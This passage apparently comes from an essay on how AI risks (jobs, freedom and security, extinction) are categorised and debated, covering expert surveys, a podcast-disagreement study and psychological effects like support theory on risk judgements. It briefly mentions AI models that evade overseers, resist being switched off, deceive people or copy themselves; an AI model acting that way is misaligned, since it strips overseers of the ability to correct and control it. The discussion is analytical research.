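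Domínguez Hernández, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, argue that discussing the three together distorts governance. They reviewed 167 papers on the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and sorted the harms into 14 categories that affect individuals, society or the natural world. Researchers wrote extensively about discrimination, privacy, copyright and the exploitation of labour, but the British summit and the Hiroshima process, a set of talks on AI among the G7 countries, gave priority to speculative catastrophes. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues call this difference a "visibility gap".

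Their review shows that governments had plenty of research on present harms to draw on, but not that ministers would have used it if nobody had mentioned extinction. The researchers reviewed papers, not budgets or the time ministers spent on each subject. Alarm about extinction could also bring in new money. If that money pays for ten more inspectors at the regulator, five can test advanced models and the other five can join the twenty who already check ordinary software.

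Some institutions have narrowed their work. Bengio and colleagues left bias and privacy out of their 2026 report, and companies' safety frameworks don't cover jobs. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. But the government did this to concentrate on crime and national security. Freedom therefore received less attention partly because of security, which belongs to the same category in Ganascia's classification, and not only because of talk of machines overtaking humanity.

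*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) suggests another worry, that rules written to prevent catastrophes will protect the largest companies from competition. Suppose a licence to train models costs $2 million in paperwork and tests. That is 0.02% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion a year, and 20% for one that earns $10 million. The paper acknowledges that the effect depends on how the rules are designed. A law that exempted models trained with little computing power would spare most small companies this cost.

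The distraction argument is therefore weak when applied to public opinion, and it remains unproven for institutions. Settling whether it holds for institutions would require following budgets and staff over several years and working out what governments would otherwise have done.

### When dismissing one fear discredits the others

The opposite danger is that dismissing one risk may discredit the others. If a writer calls the overtaking of humanity science fiction and then discusses unemployment in the same tone, readers may conclude that worries about unemployment are far-fetched too.

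The dismissal may be unjustified. *Big bang, low bar* replies to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", and to a *Washington Post* article that called the danger purely hypothetical. The title refers to the sensible principle that the bigger a possible disaster is, the less evidence we need before investigating it. Engineers, for example, plan for reactor meltdowns while they are still hypothetical.

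Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, think that each side of the debate can narrow governments' choices. They compared manifestos by people who fear extinction, by "accelerationists" who want to unleash AI, and by scholars who stress present-day inequality. Each group has its own assumptions about which risks count, and policies that don't fit those assumptions may never be considered.

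Ganascia's article is a good test of the worry about tone, because he answers all three fears in one short passage at the end. The title in The UNESCO Courier, "Artificial intelligence: between myth and reality", encourages readers to sort what follows into one or the other. He introduces his answer on work with "if we examine the reality", then moves to freedom with "similarly" and to extinction with "finally", so the three answers read as a single reassurance.

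But he makes three different kinds of claim. His statement that work isn't disappearing is an observation, which employment figures could confirm or refute. His statement about freedom is conditional on people remaining vigilant. His claim that machines pose no threat because they have no will of their own is a philosophical argument, which nobody could have settled by examining the world as it was in 2018. The word "similarly" can make it easy to miss the move from what is happening to what might happen if people are careful.

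The complaint about his tone is therefore justified, but it would be unfair to accuse him of using the third fear to discredit the other two. He applied his remark about science fiction only to artificial beings that compete with humans, not to worries about jobs or privacy.

A writer can also dismiss one fear and take the others seriously. The editorial in the same issue insists that AI cannot think, but still discusses uses that are already questionable. Oliver, Schölkopf and colleagues played down superintelligence because they wanted people to worry more about present harms. Whether a dismissal carries over to the other fears probably depends on what the writer says next, but Hoes and Gilardi's experiments didn't test this, because they used headlines that warned about AI or praised it and none that debunked a fear.

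### Do people disagree about jobs and extinction for the same reasons?

Economists use payroll records to study AI's effects on work, and governments can respond with retraining, benefits or taxes. Statisticians need a screening program's error rates to find out whether it is unfair, and the applicants it rejects need a way to appeal. Researchers study loss of control by testing how models behave, and the proposed remedies range from better training to not building the models at all. Few people know all three subjects well, and a labour economist might have little to say about whether a model would resist being switched off.

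A joint debate might still work if people disagreed about these subjects in much the same way. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) compares the reasoning of guests in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an American interview programme, from April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models separately broke down each guest's remarks about AI's risks into conclusions and the premises behind them, and a third merged the results. The models labelled each premise as a definition, a current fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, or a value judgement, and filled in premises that the speaker had left unstated.

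Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks catastrophic risks are overstated, predicts that everyone will have an AI assistant at least as smart as any AI that tries to manipulate them, and that the assistant will block manipulation as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible, and compares it to writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century. Both men regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure.

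Koçak and colleagues paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one on the same subject, leaving out pairs from the same speaker. This gave 9,182 pairs on existential risk and 2,358 on employment. They used the models to check whether the two conclusions in each pair contradicted each other and, if so, to identify the "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled everything else. The average shares were as follows, with definitions making up the small remainder.

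| Subject of the root disagreement | Existential risk | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Causes and effects | 40.1% | 37.8% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 47.8% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 7.5% |
| Values | 11.1% | 6.7% |

In both debates, people mostly disagree about what AI will do and why, and much less about whether the outcome would be bad. Claims about causes and forecasts together account for about 66% of the root disagreements on existential risk and 86% of those on employment. These shares are larger than the share of premises that such claims make up. In the employment arguments, for instance, forecasts were only 18.9% of the premises but nearly half of the root disagreements.

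The questions are different, however. On employment, optimists rely on history, in which machines took over routine tasks and people moved to better ones. Pessimists reply that this pattern will break because AI can now do the thinking too. On existential risk, optimists see AI as something people design and can therefore control, while pessimists expect abilities and failures that nobody planned. Ganascia was on the optimistic side of both debates, but he could be right about one and wrong about the other, since the history of weaving machines is very little evidence of whether a superintelligence would obey.

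People with opposite attitudes to employment are also less opposed than they sound. Only 37% of the pairings of an optimistic and a pessimistic view on employment were contradictory, compared with 82% on existential risk. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs and think the change will be good on average. Altman sees no cause for concern, while Dalio thinks it will produce dangerous inequality unless governments plan for it. They disagree partly about cause and effect, such as whether the gains will spread by themselves, and partly about what society owes to those who lose out.

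Koçak and colleagues suggest that new evidence can settle forecasts and research can narrow disagreements about causes, while people have to negotiate about values. This is sensible advice for employment, because if a forecast for 2030 proves too optimistic, a government can raise benefits in 2031. But waiting for evidence is a poor way to settle a forecast about extinction, since, as Yampolskiy says, there would be no second chance. The two debates can therefore have the same structure and still call for different policies.

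The results come from one podcast whose guests lean towards science and technology, so trade unionists or civil-rights lawyers might disagree in other ways. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 chains of reasoning, but they were checking how well the models had extracted the arguments, not how well the models had compared them. The study's third subject was human relationships rather than freedom and security. Values and definitions seemed to matter more in that subject, though the sample was too small to be sure. Arguments about surveillance may well be similar, because people who agree on what a camera does can still disagree about how much privacy to give up for safety.

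### The case for a joint debate

Ganascia's three fears share some causes. One general-purpose model can write advertising copy, search a police database and help design its successor. A few companies build most of the leading models, and competition pushes them to release new ones quickly. A loss of work may also lead to a loss of control, as Kulveit and colleagues argue.

Because the three kinds of risk have some causes in common, some remedies can address more than one of them. Outside inspectors with access to an unreleased model could check whether it helps hackers, treats people unfairly or evades its overseers, though they couldn't measure its effect on employment. Legal protection for staff who report problems would help with almost any danger that a company might prefer to hide.

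A joint debate may also win wider support. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have failed to keep the public engaged, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern rises when a message is about closer harms, such as lost jobs or damage to relationships and mental health.

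The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, combines near and distant fears in one sentence of its introduction. That sentence mentions economic obsolescence, losses of freedom, national security risks and human extinction, and so covers all three of Ganascia's categories. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. It has 71,390 signatures. The signatories include eight Nobel laureates, according to the Future of Life Institute, and political opponents such as Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. They did not have to agree on which danger is worst to support the ban.

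Euronews (2025) pointed out that Altman and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, who have both warned about superintelligence, did not sign the call for a ban. Altman had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, which contained no specific demands on his company. Executives may find talk of extinction useful only until someone proposes a ban.

Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* objects that weaving such concerns into a "terrifying fantasy" could drown out sober discussion. It argues that replacing "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" makes the claim much more plausible. That may be true, but a technology more likely to save humanity than destroy it would still need safety testing, as medicines do. A better objection is that the ban would do little about two of the three fears as people now experience them, because ordinary AI, not superintelligence, is making it harder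 for some young programmers to find work and causing false face matches at stations.

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a bill that links the fears to a remedy that would also affect present AI. It would stop the construction of data centres in the United States until national safeguards were in place, as Daly (2026) reports in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*. According to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), published by Senator Sanders's office, the safeguards would have to ensure that AI didn't threaten health, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity", and that workers shared in the wealth it produced.

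The long list of concerns did not attract a broad coalition. When Representative Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version, her office named nine cosponsors, all Democrats. A moratorium would cost investors money and eliminate some construction jobs, whereas signing a statement does neither.

Joint campaigns also make it easy to be careless about the evidence for each fear. At a press conference on the bill, Ocasio-Cortez said that AI was responsible for more than 54,000 layoffs in 2025, according to Engadget's *Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduce a bill to pause US data center construction*. Like other counts of "AI layoffs", the figure is weak evidence of what AI caused. Even a perfect count of layoffs would not be evidence about the future of humanity, so a campaign that raises both needs separate evidence for each.

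## Do the categories change what people judge likely or important?

Psychologists have found two ways a list of risks can affect people's judgements, even if nobody argues for anything on it. People tend to think an event more likely when its description names specific forms it could take. And when they divide probability among several options, they lean towards equal shares. Ganascia's list has one entry for everything from phone scams to autonomous weapons and another for the overtaking of humanity alone, so both tendencies could affect how his readers weigh the three fears.

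### Naming the parts of a risk

In one experiment, people judged on average that 58% of American deaths are from natural causes. Another group estimated the same share in three parts, heart disease (22%), cancer (18%) and other natural causes (33%), which add up to 73%.

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explained such results by proposing that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description A has a support, s(A), which is the strength of the evidence a person has in mind for it. If either A or B must be true, but not both, the judged probability of A is

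s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B)).

Naming the parts of a hypothesis tends to raise its support, because it reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked or makes those possibilities more vivid. In a made-up example, a survey asks whether AI will seriously damage people's freedom or security within ten years. For one reader, "yes" has a support of 2 and "no" has a support of 8, so the reader answers 2 ÷ (2 + 8), or 20%. Another version names surveillance, fraud and autonomous weapons, each with a support of 1. The reader's answer is now 3 ÷ (3 + 8), or about 27%, although the reader has learned nothing new about AI.

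Expertise doesn't prevent this. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half of the doctors divided 100% among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50% on average. The other half, whose list also named appendicitis and two other conditions, gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%. The average for gastroenteritis was 31% on the short list and 16% on the long one.

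The possibilities listed also affected what people recommended. Redelmeier and colleagues told medical students about a woman with a fever and a headache. When the description mentioned several possible diagnoses, 32% of the students recommended a head scan, compared with 20% when it mentioned only sinusitis. By analogy, readers of Ganascia's list may give too little thought to harms it leaves out, such as environmental damage.

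People's probabilities can also add up to more than 100% when they judge each possibility separately. In *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment* (1997), Koehler, Brenner and Tversky told 115 people that a student was majoring in one of four social sciences, and asked how likely each major was given a course the student had taken. Only seven people gave probabilities that totalled 100% or less.

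According to support theory, this happens because people don't think through everything that "some other subject" includes. Suppose each of the four subjects has a support of 1. Someone who fully considered the other three would give each subject 1 ÷ (1 + 3), or 25%, and the total would be 100%. If "some other subject" gets only half the combined support of the other three, each subject gets 1 ÷ (1 + 1.5), or 40%, and the total is 160%.

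Koehler and colleagues also found that the total rose when the evidence fitted all four subjects better. A powerful new AI model might have a similar effect, since people could take it as evidence for every danger at once. A student has only one major, but AI could cause both mass unemployment and mass surveillance, so it isn't necessarily a mistake for their probabilities to rise together and add up to more than 100%. Such a total is an error only when the options exclude each other, for example when people judge which of Ganascia's three fears will do the most damage.

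Naming parts doesn't always make the whole seem more likely. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, found that naming typical examples had no effect and that naming atypical ones lowered people's estimates. Support theory in its original form cannot account for either result. The findings also suggest that illustrating the overtaking of humanity with a machine that turns the planet into paperclips may make it sound less likely than giving no example.

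Numbers can have the same effect. In seven main experiments, Karmarkar and Kupor (2022) found that people thought an outcome less likely when they knew the probability of each route to it. Each route is less likely than the outcome itself, and these smaller figures seem to lower people's overall estimate.

How likely a catastrophe seems also depends on whether the parts are alternative routes to it or steps that must all happen first. Adding routes raises the probability, while adding necessary steps, such as Bales's ten claims about disempowerment, lowers it. A writer can therefore make almost anything look improbable by dividing one route into many steps and overlooking the other routes.

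### Leaning towards equal shares

People's probability estimates can depend on how a question divides up the possibilities, which psychologists call partition dependence. Suppose someone who knows nothing about the weather is asked how likely it is that next Sunday will be hotter than any other day of the week. They may think of two possibilities, that it will or that it won't, and start from 1/2. If they are asked instead how likely it is that the hottest day of the week will be Sunday, they may think of seven days and start from 1/7. In *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) found that people's answers lean towards whichever starting point the wording suggests.

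In a study with three questions of this kind, exactly the equal share, such as 1/7, made up 49% of answers to the many-way wording but only 19% of answers to the two-way wording. People still leaned toward the equal share when they had some evidence. After reading part of a letter of recommendation, their median estimate of a job applicant's chances was 40% with the two-way wording and 23% with the many-way wording.

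These studies were small, with 20 to 74 people in each group. Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated four of them with 603 Americans in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*. They found the same lean, but weaker, in most of the probability questions. They found no consistent support for it in a study where people chose whether to take a bet. The wording of a question may therefore change people's estimates without changing their decisions.

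In 2005 Craig Fox and Robert Clemen extended the idea to cases where people divide probability among the entries on a list they have been handed, as experts often do when advising on a decision. A simple way to model this is to mix the share that the evidence supports with an equal share for every entry. Suppose the evidence gives the overtaking of humanity a 5% chance of being the most damaging of AI's effects, and a reader's answer leans 30% of the way towards equal shares. With a list of three categories, the reader's answer is

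0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 33.3% ≈ 13.5%.

With a list of seven, it is

0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 14.3% ≈ 7.8%.

These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured how strongly people lean toward equal shares when they think about AI. But if they do so at all, they will overestimate the least likely entry on a short list. Both findings also predict that people will give a category more weight when a list divides it into several entries, because each new entry can attract its own support and its own equal share.

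### Do these effects apply to AI risks?

No published experiment appears to have tested either effect on AI risks. Researchers could do so cheaply by giving half the participants Ganascia's three categories, giving the other half a list that splits freedom and security into five entries, and asking both groups to divide 100 points among the entries on their list.

There is good evidence that wording matters in a related case, forecasts of when machines will be able to do all human work. AI Impacts, a research group in California, has repeatedly surveyed AI researchers on this question. In October 2023, it asked some of its 2,778 respondents when unaided machines could accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. It asked others when every occupation would be fully automatable, and their combined forecast gave a 50%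 chance by 2116.

An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation too. The 69-year gap is therefore very hard to justify. It wasn't a fluke, since the previous year's survey gave 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations. The gap matters more here than the dates themselves, all four of which look late given recent progress.

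We can't tell from the survey why the two questions got different answers. Before answering the question about occupations, researchers had to give dates for particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and think of one that would be among the last to be automated. This may have made the obstacles to automation more vivid, as support theory would predict. But the questions also differed in other ways. For example, only people who got the question about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

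Another pair of questions in the same survey comes closer to a test. Some researchers estimated the probability that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and their median answer was 5%. Others estimated the probability that people's *inability to control* advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10%. The second probability can't be higher than the first, because losing control is only one way advances in AI could cause that outcome. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. Still, the difference is in the direction that support theory predicts, and the respondents were specialists.

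### What 272 experts ranked highest

The largest attempt to rank AI risks is a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. The study covered the 24 subdomains in MIT's repository of AI risks.

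The experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each one. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for instance, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. They did this twice, first assuming governments and companies carry on as they are, and then assuming they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

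These five risks had the highest average severity if nothing changes.

| Risk | Average severity, from 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

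"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities such as deceiving people, designing weapons or self-copying, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or the AI's own goals. "Competitive dynamics" means a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems. The severity scores are so close that the order within the top five means very little.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if nothing changes. With practical efforts to reduce the risks, five stayed above 10%. Three were at 12% (dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm) and two at 11% (concentration of power, and inequality and unemployment). Each of Ganascia's three categories arguably covers at least one of the five, but none covers environmental harm, which tied for first.

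The experts thought that users and the general public were the most vulnerable to these risks, and that governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose AI had the most responsibility for addressing them. Ganascia asked individuals to be vigilant about their privacy, whereas most of the panel would presumably have asked those more responsible groups to protect it.

### How far to trust the figures

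The probabilities are startling, but "catastrophic" covers a wide range of outcomes, including a loss of $100 billion, which is less than a thousandth of the world's annual output. Saeri and colleagues contrast their figures with those from forecasting tournaments, which put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. Both sets of figures could be right, because one of those tournaments defined a catastrophe as at least 800 million deaths.

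Partition dependence may also have raised the lowest estimates. An equal share for each of the five levels would be 20%. If an expert who thought a catastrophe impossible leaned 30% of the way towards equal shares, they would report

0.7 × 0% + 0.3 × 20% = 6%.

The experts in the study put no risk below 5%, even with efforts to reduce it. That is roughly the minimum we would expect if they leaned this strongly toward equal shares, though they may simply have believed their estimates. The same lean would barely change the figure for dangerous capabilities, since 21.5% is already close to an equal share. It would also not change the order of the risks, provided that the experts leaned about equally on all of them. The ranking is therefore probably more trustworthy than the percentages.

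Nobody asked the panel how likely AI was to cause at least one catastrophe. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, that probability would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the results this way because the risks are probably correlated. Another reason for caution is that, according to support theory, people who judge 24 risks one at a time tend to give higher figures than people who judge them all at once.

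The choice of experts also matters, because they specialise in AI risks and may be more worried than AI experts in general. Some nominated themselves, and the experts were rating subjects they had chosen to work on. They had no record of accurate forecasts, and specialists have tended to give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than the best forecasters do. But a good general forecaster might struggle to tell 24 technical risks apart.

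### Why different rankings can't be compared

The Delphi study contains two rankings of risks that differ. Besides rating severity, all the experts picked the three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first (26.8%), followed by the concentration of power (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and then dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared reality (21.6% each). Relying too heavily on AI came eighth among these concerns but only 20th for severity. This may be partly because experts could pick risks outside their own field, but they may also have cared about something the severity scale did not capture.

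When people can pick only three entries, similar entries split the vote. Disinformation and the loss of a shared reality are closely related, since disinformation is a common cause of that loss. If the list had combined them, between 22.1% and 43.7% of the experts would have picked the new entry, depending on how many had picked both. If more than 26.8% had picked it, it would have been the top concern, even though no expert had changed their mind about AI.

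Surveys of the public use still other lists of risks. In an August 2024 survey, published in April 2025, the Pew Research Center asked more than 5,000 American adults how concerned they were about several possible effects of AI. About 78% were extremely or very concerned about people using AI to impersonate others, 71% about the misuse of personal information and 56% about job losses. Pew put the same questions to about 1,000 AI experts, and only 25% were that concerned about job losses.

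Pew's results and the Delphi study's don't really conflict, although Pew's seem to show that experts aren't very worried about work and the Delphi study's seem to show that they think it could lead to a catastrophe. Pew asked how concerned people were about job losses and let them decide what counted as serious. The Delphi study grouped unemployment with inequality and asked about harm above a fixed threshold within five years. The two panels also consisted of different kinds of expert. Pew's question left out loss of control over AI, so we can't tell where that fear would have ranked.

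Comparisons within one survey are much more reliable than comparisons between surveys. Pew's 31-point gap between the public and experts on job losses is informative because both groups answered the same question. So is the fall in the Delphi panel's estimates once its members assumed that governments and companies would act.

Researchers can try to avoid the problem by not giving people a list. In *Particip-AI* (Mun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), 295 Americans each thought of a task for AI and described in their own words what harm it might do. They named harms that expert lists tend to miss, such as a growing distrust of institutions. But the questions still divided up the possible harms. One covered malicious misuse and another covered AI failing at the task. This left no obvious place for a translator to mention a fear of losing work to AI that is used honestly and does the job well.

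Sorting the results of different surveys into Ganascia's three categories afterwards wouldn't show how people rank those categories either. In the MIT scheme, about two of the 24 entries concern work, and many more concern freedom and security. Adding up the Delphi votes would therefore favour freedom and security, while averaging them would lower that category's score because it includes minor risks alongside major ones. The only good way to find out is to ask people about the three categories directly, with definitions, and even then the answer would apply only to that list.
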